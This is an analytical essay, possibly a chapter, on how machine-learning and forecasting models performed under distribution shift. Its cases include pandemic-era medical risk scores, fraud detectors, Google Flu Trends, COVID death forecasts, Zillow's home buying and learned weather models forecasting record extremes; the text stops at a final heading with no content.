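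The patients' ages, other illnesses and overall death rate had hardly changed, but they used medical care differently. Visits with no laboratory tests in the preceding months rose from 17.7% to 24.1% of all visits, and remote visits rose from almost none to 26.4%. In the later period, the average predicted risk of death was 1.5% for visits without preceding tests and 14.0% for the others. A lack of tests may often have meant before the pandemic that a patient was doing well, but during it sick people also stayed at home for fear of infection. A record without tests then goes with a higher risk of death than before, which is concept shift even if the patients' cancers are no different.

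Missing tests can explain only part of the drop in average predicted risk, which fell by 2.2 percentage points, from 13.2% to 11.0%. The share of visits without tests rose by 6.4 points, and scores for visits with and without tests differed by 12.5 points. Multiplying the two accounts for only 0.8 points of the drop. The shift to remote visits, which had slightly lower scores, would add little. Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that changes they couldn't measure, such as in how advanced the cancers were, may have contributed.

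Scores began to return to normal in late 2020, presumably because patients resumed routine care. The researchers recommend considering retraining but didn't test it. Retraining could have backfired, since a model retrained on records from the summer of 2020 would have learned what a missing test meant that summer, which might no longer hold once patients came back.

*Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), the peer-reviewed version of the study, reports that calibration and overall discrimination, the ability to give higher scores to patients who die than to patients who survive, did not markedly decline. This is compatible with the algorithm missing many more patients, because doctors get a prompt only when a patient's score is above a threshold. If a score drops from 11% to 9%, the doctor no longer gets the prompt, even though the calibration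 and the ranking of patients barely change.

Models that predicted death after surgery at a single hospital had a similar problem. Discrimination is usually measured by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who dies has a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* reports that the AUROC barely changed in some of the models, while the trade-off between precision and the share of deaths detected became drastically worse. Only about 1% of the patients died, so even a small increase in the share of survivors flagged could produce more false alarms than there were deaths to detect. However, the study had few patients from the first wave.

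### Seven million veterans

The largest of the medical studies, *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025), covers 7.2 million people and found a smaller effect. It examines a score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to estimate each veteran's probability of being hospitalised or dying within 90 days. The score comes from a logistic regression, a weighted sum of inputs converted into a probability, which the agency fitted to data from 2016. The agency classes the 10% of veterans with the highest scores as high risk. The study's counts give the following results.

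| Scores from December | Veterans hospitalised or dead within 90 days | Share of these classed as high risk | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.8% | 48% | 18% |
| 2017 | 3.9% | 48% | 19% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 47% | 18% |
| 2019 | 3.1% | 50% | 16% |
| 2020 | 3.0% | 48% | 14% |

The score still identified about half of the veterans who were later hospitalised or died, but its precision fell because these outcomes became rarer. A system that always flags 10% of people produces more false alarms when there are fewer cases to find. If the score had identified the same share of cases as in 2016, the lower outcome rate alone would have reduced its precision from 18.2% to 14.4%. Its actual precision was 14.2%, so this label shift could explain nearly all of the fall.

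Many inputs had also changed, including clinic visits, remote appointments and laboratory results. But when Kolla and colleagues retrained the algorithm without the inputs that seemed to contribute most to the drop in performance, its performance still fell by as much. Rescaling the probabilities would have left the ranking unchanged, so the algorithm would have flagged the same people. The agency could have flagged fewer people, but it would then have missed more of those who needed help.

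Kolla and colleagues found no significant change for the scores from 2016 to 2018, and they associate the later drift with the pandemic. But the timing makes it doubtful that the pandemic was the only cause. For scores from December 2019, the rate of hospital stays or deaths within 90 days fell by a fifth. Those 90 days ended in late March 2020, when the first American lockdowns were only a couple of weeks old, too recent to have prevented a fifth of the hospital stays and deaths since December.

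### Fraud and honest customers

Tech Brew's *Amex’s Fraud Detection AI Was Ready to Go Live. Then Covid Hit* (2021), which relies on the company's staff, reports that American Express was about to replace its fraud detector when the pandemic began. The new model runs each purchase through more than 1,000 decision trees, sequences of questions such as whether the customer has visited the store in the last six months and whether the amount is comparatively high. In March 2020, honest customers were going from store to store for supplies and spending a lot at once. This was concept shift, as in the earlier example of the bank whose honest customers began to behave oddly.

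The staff were testing the new model before its release and decided to overhaul it. In the meantime, they manually overrode the existing system for certain types of purchases it would probably have flagged as suspicious. They also added features to analyse customers' replies to fraud alerts faster, which was sensible because the replies show which flagged purchases were fraudulent.

A release that should have taken about three months took nearly a year. The new model went live for 10% of cardholders in November 2020 and reached all 112 million cards in January 2021. The delay isn't a good measure of how long adaptation takes because, according to the staff, cloud computing was so scarce that testing a single idea took up to a month. Tech Brew gives no error rates for either model, and customers never used the version that the pandemic had made obsolete. New America credits the delayed model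 with a 30% improvement over older systems, but Tech Brew attributes that figure to the company's first machine-learning model, from 2014.

Other reports conflict on how well models performed. Featurespace, which provides fraud detection to financial and insurance companies, revamped its models of customer behaviour. The trade article *Covid-19 frazzles AI fraud systems* reported that systems relying on past behaviour were struggling. But Feedzai, another provider, claimed that it didn't have to adjust its models when transactions dropped steeply, and one of its executives told FF News that performance had been more stable than the company had feared. Teradata, which sells analytics software, told Gizmodo that it had maintained the accuracy of its banking algorithms even though one client saw a fifteen-fold increase in mobile payments. All three companies had a commercial interest in how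 reliable their products looked.

Feedzai's claim has some logic. If honest customers make half as many purchases but of the same kinds, the result is at most label shift. Feedzai also argues that no single oddity raises an alarm, because its models combine many signs. Suppose 1% of purchases are fraudulent and each of several independent signs multiplies the odds of fraud by five. One sign raises the probability of fraud to about 5%, so the bank can ignore a regular customer who shops at an odd hour. Three signs raise it to 56%. Combining signs therefore protects against a change in one habit, but lockdown changed several habits at once, and a customer could easily spend more than usual in an unfamiliar store at an unusual time.

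Capital One, an American bank, is the best-known counterexample, but the source is weak. Vox Creative made *When the world changed overnight, how did A.I. adjust?* as an advertisement for the bank, without the publisher's editorial staff. The advertisement says that some machine-learning models failed but many did fine, and it gives no figures for Capital One or anyone else. Its explanation is that many of the bank's tools are designed to give more weight to newer data.

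Giving recent data more weight can help a lot. Suppose a bank halves the weight of each training example for every four weeks of its age. Four weeks into a lockdown, purchases made during the lockdown would have half the total weight, compared with about 4% if the bank weighted the last two years equally. But the model would effectively learn from only about 12 weeks of data instead of 104, so in normal times its estimates would have standard errors about three times as large. New purchases are also of limited use until the bank knows which of them were fraudulent.

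Credit models take longer to check, because a lender may not know for months or years whether a borrower will repay. There is also less evidence about how they performed. New America cites a Bank of England survey in which more than a third of banks reported that their predictive algorithms had become less accurate, but banks use such algorithms for many purposes, so this doesn't establish how credit models performed.

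### Toilet paper and empty shelves

Heaven's *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models* reported that the top ten Amazon searches in the week of 12 to 18 April 2020 were all for things like toilet paper, face masks and disinfectant, which had displaced phone cases, phone chargers and Lego. According to the Benton Institute's summary of the article, the first such changes came at the end of February and took less than a week. They appeared in Italy before Spain, France, Canada and the United States. The data came from Nozzle, a consultancy.

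These measurements show what people searched for, not how well Amazon's recommender predicted it. Amazon usually promotes products it can ship itself, but in spring 2020 it seemed to promote sellers who handled their own shipping. Amazon's distribution network was under strain, so this may have been an appropriate response to late deliveries. We would need to know what share of the recommendations customers wanted before and after to tell whether they became worse.

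A recommender can also lose accuracy without any crisis, because shops keep adding products. Suppose that each week 2% of the purchases still going to older products shift to products launched since the recommender was last trained. After half a year, 41% of purchases would be of products it has no sales history for. The problem in 2020 was different because demand suddenly changed for products with long sales histories, such as toilet paper. A system that recounts sales every day could adjust within days, while one trained on a year of purchases could take months.

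Demand for one product can also stop predicting demand for another. David Cox of IBM gave Gizmodo the example of a model that uses how often people eat out to predict where they buy groceries. When restaurants close, nearly everyone has the same value for this input, so it no longer distinguishes between shoppers. Retraining can make the model ignore the input, but it can't restore the lost information. A recovery in sales wouldn't prove that the recommender had learned what people want, because customers tend to buy what it shows them.

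Instacart, a grocery delivery company, uses a model to predict whether a store has an item in stock. Fortune (2020) reported that from mid-March, the accuracy of the company's measure of how many items shoppers found fell from 93% to 61%, and its engineers realized they had to retrain the model. The likely cause was concept shift. Before the pandemic, if a shopper found flour on Monday, the store would probably have it on Tuesday too, but this was no longer true when customers were emptying the shelves.

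The drop in Instacart's accuracy may exaggerate how much worse the model became. A model that predicts "in stock" for every item cannot distinguish available items from missing ones, but if the share of items in stock fell from 93% to 61%, its accuracy would fall by the same amount. Some of Instacart's drop may likewise reflect the increase in missing items, but estimating how much would require the accuracy of always predicting "in stock" on the same data.

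Instacart said that it had made substantial changes to the model and run it twice as often. In June 2020, Fortune reported that the company had spent the past few months overhauling its models. Instacart later wrote that its architecture at the time had struggled to keep pace with changing stock levels. This suggests that retraining the old model on newer data was not enough, though Instacart gave no figure for the recovery in either statement.

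### Which failures became public

Press reports probably make failure look more common than it was. Journalists had little reason to write about a fraud detector that kept working in April 2020, and they could find examples of broken models without learning what share of all models had failed. The Bank of England survey, by contrast, covered a known number of banks, and up to two-thirds of them did not report a loss of accuracy, though some may not have checked.

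Researchers also choose what to study. The University of Michigan had already paused its sepsis alerts when Wong and colleagues counted them. The 24 hospitals in the study differed widely, with alert rates generally rising at large hospitals and changes more mixed at smaller ones. Kolla and colleagues chose the veterans' score because the agency used it nationally and had years of records on inputs and outcomes. Neither reason depended on whether the score had failed, and they found a modest decline.

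Companies have reasons to keep quiet about failures, so their admissions are more credible than their reassurances. Teradata told Gizmodo that its system for locating people in store videos had begun to miss those who wore masks, and it had little to gain from saying so. It also said that the fraud models had kept their accuracy, but that statement helped promote its business.

Some failures attract no attention. Alerts from the sepsis model interrupted nurses, who complained within weeks. But when the cancer algorithm missed a patient, the doctor received no prompt and had no reason to think one was missing. Anyone who looked only at the number of prompts could have concluded that the patients were healthier. Parikh and colleagues found the missed patients by matching the old predictions to death records, which a clinic can't do until 180 days after a visit.

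## How have forecasts of epidemics, prices and demand failed at turning points?

The simplest forecast of a time series, called the naive forecast, repeats the latest value. For example, it predicts that next week's number of flu patients will equal this week's. If the number jumps from 100 to 200 and stays there, the naive forecast is wrong only once, but if the number grows by 30% every week, the forecast is too low every week. Few of the companies that had trouble in the pandemic published their error rates, but researchers can often check whether a sophisticated model of an epidemic or economic series did better than the naive forecast.

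### Google Flu Trends

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the weekly share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, with a delay of one to two weeks. In November 2008, Google launched Google Flu Trends, which estimated the same figure from web searches with a delay of about a day. According to *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013), Google's engineers built it by taking the 50 million most common searches from 2003 to 2007, fitting a linear regression to the weekly counts of each, and keeping the 45 that best tracked the CDC's figures.

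In April 2009, a new strain of H1N1 flu began spreading in the United States, outside the normal flu season. Google Flu Trends' national estimates stayed below the normal seasonal level from May to August. Google rebuilt the model that September using data from the first 20 weeks of the pandemic, and the new version did well in the autumn. But it greatly overestimated the flu epidemic in the winter of 2012–13.

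Olson and colleagues compared the estimates Google published at the time with the CDC's figures and emergency department visits in New York City. In the table, excess illness is illness above the seasonal baseline, and R² is the squared correlation between weekly estimates and measurements.

| Epidemic | Measured peak | Estimated peak | Estimated excess illness, as a share of measured | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
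| US, spring 2009 | 2.7% | 1.5% | 3% | 0.91 |
| New York City, spring 2009 | 14.3% | 1.4% | 2% | 0.78 |
| US, autumn 2009 | 7.7% | 7.1% | 74% | 0.98 |
| US, 2012–13 | 6.1% | 10.6% | 268% | 0.90 |
| New York City, 2012–13 | 5.9% | 12.7% | 296% | 0.94 |

The correlations are high even where the estimates were useless, because correlation doesn't depend on the size of the changes, only on whether the two series rise and fall together. In New York in spring 2009, a rise of 10 percentage points in excess visits went with a rise of only about half a point in the estimate. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), the evaluation by Google and the CDC, used such correlations. Olson and colleagues criticise it for concluding that the original model had performed well during the pandemic.

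The 2009 failure resembles that of the X-ray classifier that learned to recognise hospitals. Flu comes in winter, so any search that is common in winter tracks flu well until an epidemic arrives in May. Lecture slides from the University of Nebraska–Lincoln on the best-known critique, *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014), describe the first version of Google Flu Trends as "part flu detector, part winter detector". With 50 million candidate searches and only a few winters of data, some searches were bound to fit by chance.

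The overestimate in 2012–13 is harder to explain, because Google never disclosed the search terms. Olson and colleagues suggest that news coverage changed how people searched for health information. Lazer and colleagues also point to changes in the search engine itself. For example, Google had begun to suggest related searches, which can increase flu searches without any change in flu. Either change would be concept shift, since the same number of searches would correspond to less illness than before.

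*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) found that a naive forecast, which repeats the most recent week's share of flu-related visits, was more accurate than Google Flu Trends. The comparison runs from March 2007 to August 2015 and includes all three of Google's updates, as Behavioral Scientist's *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data* reports. A forecaster could usually have applied this rule at the time, because the CDC typically published a week's figure on the following Friday, two days before Google's estimate for the next week came out, though some figures took longer.

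The naive forecast would not have predicted the pandemic either, because the measured national share jumped past the epidemic threshold and reached its spring peak in the same week. But it would have shown the jump one report later, whereas Flu Trends still showed nothing unusual in August.

The searches did contain useful information. Lazer and colleagues combined Flu Trends with the CDC's delayed figures, continually recalibrating it, and got substantially better estimates than either source gave alone. This worked because each week's error helped predict the next. Flu Trends was too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. If the latest CDC figure showed that Flu Trends had been four points too high, Google could have subtracted about four points from the new estimate. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

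### Forecasts of COVID-19 deaths and cases

In April 2020, the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which accepted weekly forecasts from any team. By May 2022 it had collected over 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. Because teams had to submit before the outcomes were known, these forecasts test a model much better than its fit to past data does.

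For each state and week, a team forecast 23 quantiles of deaths, which are the numbers that deaths would stay below with probabilities from 1% to 99%. The hub combined all the models into an ensemble, at first by averaging their values at each quantile and from late July 2020 by taking the median, which limits the influence of an extreme model. If three models put the 97.5% quantile at 900, 1,100 and 4,000 deaths, the mean is 2,000 and the median is 1,100. The hub also published a baseline, which was the naive forecast with a range around it based on past week-to-week changes in deaths.

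Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 28 models, including the baseline and the ensemble, over 79 weeks from April 2020 to October 2021. They used the weighted interval score, which is related to the CRPS and applies to forecasts stated as quantiles. It adds up the widths of a forecast's ranges and a penalty for each range that misses the outcome. If a 50% range runs from 40 to 60 deaths and 30 people die, the width contributes 20 and the penalty is four times the miss of 10, for a total of 60. For a 95% range, the penalty is 40 times the miss.

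The ensemble's average score, adjusted for forecast difficulty, was 39% lower (better) than the baseline's. No individual model did as well. One week ahead, only 11 of the 27 other models had a lower average score than the baseline, and the best was 30% lower. Four weeks ahead, 19 beat the baseline, and the best was 43% lower. The models' forecasts also got worse further ahead, but the baseline's got worse faster. One likely reason is that deaths follow reported cases by a few weeks, so this week's cases contain information about next month's deaths that this week's deaths don't.

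The models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. The ensemble's 95% ranges contained the outcome 90% of the time overall, but less than 80% of the time in some of the waves Cramer and colleagues examined, including those in North Dakota and Florida. The ensemble's worst four-week forecasts were for early December 2020, in the middle of the winter surge, when 15 of 26 other models forecast better.

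Forecasts of cases were worse. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, found that only 7 of 22 models beat the baseline for states and territories, and 11 did for the country as a whole. As the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves grew, the forecasts' 95% ranges contained the reported number of cases less than half the time. The models most often forecast an increase when cases were at a peak. The CDC stopped posting the case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set, the reported number fell outside the ensemble's 95% range for most locations, even one week ahead.

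The difference between deaths and cases suggests that much of the models' success came from early warning in the data, which was mostly missing for cases. Past case counts also can't show when a new variant like Omicron will appear. But better forecasts may have been possible once a wave was growing. LNQ-ens1, a model whose team adjusted its weights by hand every week, beat the hub's ensemble on most measures, and its ranges contained the true value about as often as stated in every phase of the epidemic it covered. But the team stopped submitting in June 2021, so the model made no forecasts for the Delta or Omicron waves.

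### How policy changed the outcome and the data

The hub asked for forecasts that allowed for every way policy and behaviour might change. According to Cramer and colleagues, most models instead made specific assumptions about the coming weeks, and only 7 of the 28 explicitly assumed that social distancing or other behaviour would change. Lopez and colleagues found that 3 of the 26 case models they studied explicitly assumed such a change.

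Suppose a state has 1,000 deaths a week, growing by 30% a week. At that rate, it will have about 2,860 a week after four weeks. If earlier restrictions now start to take effect and deaths fall by 20% a week instead, it will have about 410. A model that extends the trend will forecast about seven times the actual number. The naive forecast of 1,000 will be only 2.4 times the actual number, although it would have been far too low if the growth had continued. Sometimes the forecast prompts the restrictions, which makes it performative in the sense described earlier.

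Policy also changed which infections became reported cases. If 10,000 people are infected in a week and 40% of them appear in the statistics, the state reports 4,000 cases. If 12,000 are infected the next week, but more people test at home and only 30% appear in the statistics, it reports 3,600. Infections have risen by 20% while reported cases have fallen by 10%, so a model that forecast infections perfectly would get the direction of reported cases wrong.

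Lopez and colleagues note that the definition of a case varied between states and over time, partly because of laboratory capacity and home tests. Their main results hardly changed when they left out weeks with outlying values or counts that were later revised. But a gradual change in who gets tested may produce neither outliers nor revisions, so this check can miss it. Early in a pandemic, a good score on reported cases is therefore weaker evidence that a model represents the epidemic accurately than a good score on deaths. Death counts depend less on who takes a test, though their reporting had irregularities too.

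### Zillow's house purchases

Zillow, an American property website, publishes the Zestimate, a computer-generated estimate of what a home is worth. In 2018, it started Zillow Offers, a business that bought homes, renovated them quickly and resold them, so its profit depended on future prices. A spokesperson told CNN Business that the company used the Zestimate only as a starting point, and that the hard part was forecasting what a home would sell for three to six months later.

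During the pandemic, house prices stalled and then rose at record speed. By the autumn of 2021, the market was cooling. In its third-quarter results, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would wind down Zillow Offers, its home-buying business, because home prices were far less predictable than it had expected. The company wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow had bought 9,680 homes in the quarter and sold 3,032.

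If the write-down applies to the homes bought in that quarter, as Bisnow reports, it comes to about $31,000 per home. Zillow was offering some 7,000 homes to investors for about $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, so the pricing error was roughly 8%. An 8% error isn't especially bad for a six-month forecast of a single house's price. If the errors had been independent and typically about 8%, the average error over 9,680 homes would have been less than 0.1%. But a change in the market affects all the homes at once, so owning more of them doesn't reduce the average error it causes.

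Zillow's loss reflected a business decision as well as model error. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Zillow Offers lost more than $380 million in the quarter. The $304 million write-down was at most about four-fifths of that, and the rest came from other costs of the business. The write-down also depended on how many homes Zillow chose to buy. If it had bought only as many as it sold, with the same error on each, the write-down would have been about $95 million. On this rough calculation, the decision to expand accounts for two-thirds of the write-down.

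The two causes are hard to separate completely, because overpriced offers attract more sellers, so they can cause rapid growth in purchases. Owners can refuse a low offer, so the homes a company buys tend to be those for which it offered too much, even if its estimates are right on average. Labour shortages also mattered, because delayed renovations mean later sales, which require forecasts further ahead. Zillow had first given the shortages as its reason for pausing purchases, two weeks before it blamed forecasting, according to Fortune (2021).

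We can't tell from Zillow's loss figures whether a naive forecast that prices would stay the same would have done better. In a boom, a company using that forecast offers less than one that expects prices to keep rising, so it would have lost less on each home when the market cooled, but it would also have bought few homes during the boom. Two competitors, Opendoor and Offerpad, began to buy less in the summer, when they were wary of market fluctuations. To do this, they only had to recognise that their forecasts had become less reliable.

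The Real Deal (2022) later put the business's loss for 2021 at about $880 million, including more than half a billion in write-downs. But National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Group Reports Fourth Quarter & Full Year Results* (2022) reported that Zillow lost less on homes in the fourth quarter than it had expected. A write-down is a forecast of what homes will sell for, so the company seems to have underestimated prices just after overestimating them.

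### Models pretrained on other series

Google Flu Trends learned from a few winters of one disease. Developers have since trained large neural networks, such as Google's TimesFM and Amazon's Chronos, on huge collections of unrelated time series. Given the history of a new series, these models can forecast it without further training. In principle, such a model may have encountered thousands of sudden breaks in other series during training and learned what tends to follow.

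Pretrained forecasting models are difficult to test fairly, because the test series may have been in their training data. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, cite a finding that only about 6% of 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 such models had never appeared in any model's training data. They therefore generated 7,200 new series from nine known processes and compared forecasts of the next 12 steps. They tested TimesFM-3, which Google released on 31 August 2026, against classical methods such as ARIMA, which forecasts a series from its own recent values and recent forecast errors. An automatic procedure chose the form of each ARIMA model.

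In one process, the level wanders slightly around 100 and then jumps by 20, ten times the standard deviation of the noise. The jump comes 70% of the way through the history given to the models, since no method could have predicted a jump still to come. This tests whether they forecast from the new level or drift back to the old one. TimesFM-3 was slightly more accurate than the classical methods, but its main advantage was in its stated uncertainty. The classical methods treated the jump as evidence that the series was always that volatile, so their 80% ranges were very wide and contained 97% to nearly 100% of outcomes. TimesFM-3's ranges were about half as wide and contained 83% to 89%.

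Series that rise along an S-shaped curve to a plateau caused more trouble. While they were still approaching the plateau, the naive forecast had an error up to 5.65 times that of the best method. Ebrahim and colleagues later added a test with 48-step forecasts, in which some of the series had already flattened near 200 when the forecast began. All three pretrained models they ran on this test forecast a decline that never happened.

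| Method | Average forecast at step 48 | Error over 48 steps |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-2.5 | 98 | 12.22 |
| TimesFM-3 | 128 | 8.37 |
| Chronos-2 | 146 | 5.30 |
| Automatic ARIMA | not reported | 2.51 |
| Naive | the last value | 1.11 |

The error is the mean absolute error divided by the average step-to-step change in the history. Ebrahim and colleagues can't say what in the models causes this failure, but it is serious because anyone looking at a plot of the series would see that it had levelled off.

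Over 12 steps, TimesFM-3 was the most dependable method. Its error was at most 1.31 times that of the best method for a given process and length of history, while automatic ARIMA's reached 2.22 times. Pretraining in general doesn't seem to explain this, because four other pretrained models had worst cases of 2.18 to 3.06 times. ARIMA's worst result came from a process with yearly seasons and only two years of data, so it is unrelated to breaks.

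The most relevant test on real data used 101 monthly American economic series. The models received 20 years of history up to December 2024 and forecast January 2025 to June 2026, a period after the reported end of TimesFM-3's training data. Automatic ARIMA had the lowest average error, 0.540, compared with 0.607 for TimesFM-3, but the difference was not statistically significant. A few series account for much of TimesFM-3's higher average error. For example, short-term interest rates had fallen in 2024, and the model continued the fall to levels far below the actual rates.

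Pretraining may help most soon after a break, when only a little of the history is still relevant. Ebrahim and colleagues cut 1,000 monthly series from an older forecasting competition to their last 24 months. TimesFM-3's error was 1.046, compared with 1.175 for automatic ARIMA and 1.096 for the best classical method, which combined three others. With the full histories, TimesFM-3 and the combination did equally well. But the researchers didn't test whether the difference at 24 months was significant, and they removed the older data rather than giving the models older data that had become misleading.

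### Scoring the turning points

An average score mostly reflects ordinary weeks. Suppose 50 weekly forecasts cover 45 calm weeks and 5 turning points. A naive forecast is off by 10 cases in each calm week and by 50 at each turning point, for an average of 14. A trained model is off by 4 in each calm week and by 75 at each turning point, for an average of about 11. The model's average error is 21% lower, but its errors are 50% larger at the turning points, when a hospital most needs a forecast.

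Scoring only the turning points creates a different problem, because a forecaster who predicts a surge every week will look excellent in the weeks with a surge. Cramer and colleagues therefore recommend looking at both the overall score and the important moments, and warn that a single score that rewards good forecasts in both is difficult to design. The choice of error measure also matters. For a product that sells in only 30% of months, Ebrahim and colleagues found that predicting zero sales every month had a lower mean absolute error than any of the forecasting models, even though a shop that followed this forecast would never stock the product.

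A forecaster who sees a steep rise usually can't tell from the series alone whether it is about to stop. A wider forecast range covers more of the possible outcomes. The naive baseline always predicted no change, which was wrong while COVID-19 cases were rising or falling, yet it beat most models in those phases. Lopez and colleagues attribute its better scores to its wider ranges. They add that wider ranges alone aren't enough, because a public health agency needs forecasts that are precise as well as reliable.

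## Can learned weather models forecast weather outside the record?

Weather provides the best-measured test of how well learned models predict events unlike any in their training data. Forecasts can be checked within days, and almost every learned forecast can be compared with a physics-based one for the same place and hour. A large study published in April 2026 found that physics-based models forecast unprecedented events better than learned models did. Newer studies dispute this, and much of the disagreement is about how to score the forecasts.

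### Learned and physics-based models

A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses physical equations to calculate, step by step, how the air in each cell will move, warm or cool. The same equations apply whether or not the weather breaks a historical record. Learned models are usually compared with the physics-based model run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The centre runs its model once at high resolution to produce a single forecast, called HRES. It also runs an ensemble of 50 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions, and their spread indicates how uncertain the forecast is.

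GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi are neural networks that contain no physical equations. They learned from about four decades of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Each network takes the state of the atmosphere, predicts the state some hours later, and starts the next step from that prediction. A forecast takes minutes on a single graphics processor, but most networks still need a physics-based system to estimate the current weather.

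### Storms missing from the training data

One way to test whether a network can go beyond its examples is to remove some of them from its training data. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment that some of them published with other collaborators in 2025. That team trained versions of FourCastNet, another learned weather model, on past weather with strong tropical cyclones removed. A version that had seen no cyclones of category 3 or above could not forecast cyclones of category 5, the highest category of wind speed. When these strong cyclones were removed from only the Atlantic or only the Pacific, the network could forecast category 5 cyclones everywhere, including in that basin.

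So the network could transfer what it had learned about strong cyclones from one ocean to another. Sun and colleagues argue that this works only between storms with similar dynamics. The versions differed in their training data, so the first result is good evidence that the missing examples caused the failure. But category 2 to category 5 is a large jump, and we can't infer from the result whether a network that had seen category 4 cyclones could forecast a category 5.

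Sun and colleagues also tested whether GraphCast predicted Dubai's 2024 rainfall well because it had learned from similar storms in other regions. In ERA5, a 100-kilometre square around the city had 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, and the previous maximum was 33. GraphCast predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. The researchers capped the rainfall of similar storms elsewhere at 30 millimetres per 12 hours in the data, left Dubai's own history unchanged, and trained GraphCast further on the altered version. GraphCast then predicted slightly more than 30 millimetres for Dubai, although it still predicted the winds and pressure patterns correctly.

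This is good evidence that the Dubai forecast depended on rainfall in other regions. It is weaker evidence that GraphCast can't extrapolate, because GraphCast learned from the altered data that even very moist storms bring no more than 30 millimetres of rain, which is false. Deleting the storms and training a new network would be a cleaner test, but Sun and colleagues considered this too expensive for GraphCast.

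They also examined five of the heaviest rainstorms of this type from 2020 to 2023. Each brought about 90 to 100 millimetres in 12 hours, but GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60, even though its training data included a similar storm with about 126. They conclude that a network that does poorly on extremes like those in its training data is unlikely to extrapolate to stronger ones. However, they attribute part of the shortfall to smoothing, which has a different cause from a failure to extrapolate.

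### The pull toward the average

Developers often train weather networks to minimise the squared error of a single forecast. Suppose a storm five days away is equally likely to bring a town 60 millimetres of rain or none. A forecast of 60 millimetres has an expected squared error of ½ × 60² = 1,800. A forecast of 30 millimetres has a squared error of 30² = 900 in either case, the lowest possible expected value. Training therefore pushes the network to forecast 30 millimetres, even though the town will get either 60 millimetres or none.

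The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the mean of the possible outcomes. As the lead time grows, the possible outcomes spread out, and their mean becomes milder than the worst of them. Small location errors also favor milder forecasts. A network that puts a downpour in the wrong valley is penalized for both the rain it missed and the rain it wrongly predicted, so it can reduce its loss by predicting a weaker shower over both valleys.

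FuXi's forecasts for Dubai look like an example of this. It predicted a peak of about 25 millimetres of rain five days ahead, which was below the old record, but 44 millimetres one day ahead, well above it. Because FuXi had the same training data both times, Sun and colleagues attribute most of the five-day shortfall to smoothing rather than to the rarity of the event.

### A quarter of a million records

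In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) made the first broad comparison of the two kinds of model on unprecedented weather. They divided the land outside Antarctica into 244,450 cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and highest wind speed in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. In 2020, the weather broke these records 162,751 times for heat, 32,991 times for cold and 53,345 times for wind. One heatwave can account for many of these cases, since it covers many cells and may last for days.

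Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three networks forecast wind better. For record-breaking weather alone, HRES had smaller errors than every network at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest at short lead times. The results for 2018 were similar.

The networks predicted temperatures too low for heat records and too high for cold ones. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft cap near each location's previous extreme. They also predicted too few records. As the margin grew, HRES slightly underestimated heat and wind records, but its error on cold records hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that learned weather models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

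### The forecaster's dilemma

A perfect forecast of the average can produce the same pattern. Suppose that

outcome = signal + noise

where both terms are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The forecaster observes the signal exactly and can't know anything about the noise. The best single forecast, measured by squared error, is the signal itself.

In cases where the outcome was 4, half of that came from the signal on average and half from the noise, so the forecasts average 2. When the outcome is 6, they average 3. The forecaster underpredicts by 2 in the first group and by 3 in the second, so the error grows in proportion to the outcome. The example involves no training data and no limit on what the forecaster can predict. *Beyond the record* gives a general proof. Selecting outcomes above a threshold raises their average but leaves the forecasts unchanged, and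 if the forecaster's information is fixed, raising the threshold never narrows the gap.

Scoring forecasts only on extreme outcomes also rewards exaggeration, as with the epidemic forecaster who predicts a surge every week. Over all cases, a forecaster who doubles the signal has a mean squared error of 2, compared with 1 for the honest forecaster. But when the outcome is 4, the exaggerated forecasts average 4 and have a mean squared error of 2, compared with 4.5 for the honest ones. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma.

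In one check for this problem, Zhang and colleagues selected cases by the forecasts instead of the outcomes, taking those in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast predicted a record. HRES still had the smaller errors.

The dilemma explains why the networks' forecasts were too mild, but not why HRES did better. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, point out that HRES is a single physical run and therefore isn't smoothed toward the mean. That would not be enough to give it an advantage in the example, because a run consisting of the signal plus fresh noise, unrelated to the noise in the outcome, also averages 2 when the outcome is 4. The effect of selection should also be smallest in short-range forecasts, when little is uncertain, but HRES had its largest advantage there. HRES may have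 had better information about records, or it may have exaggerated the extremes. The comparison may also have favoured it.

### Which data to use as the truth

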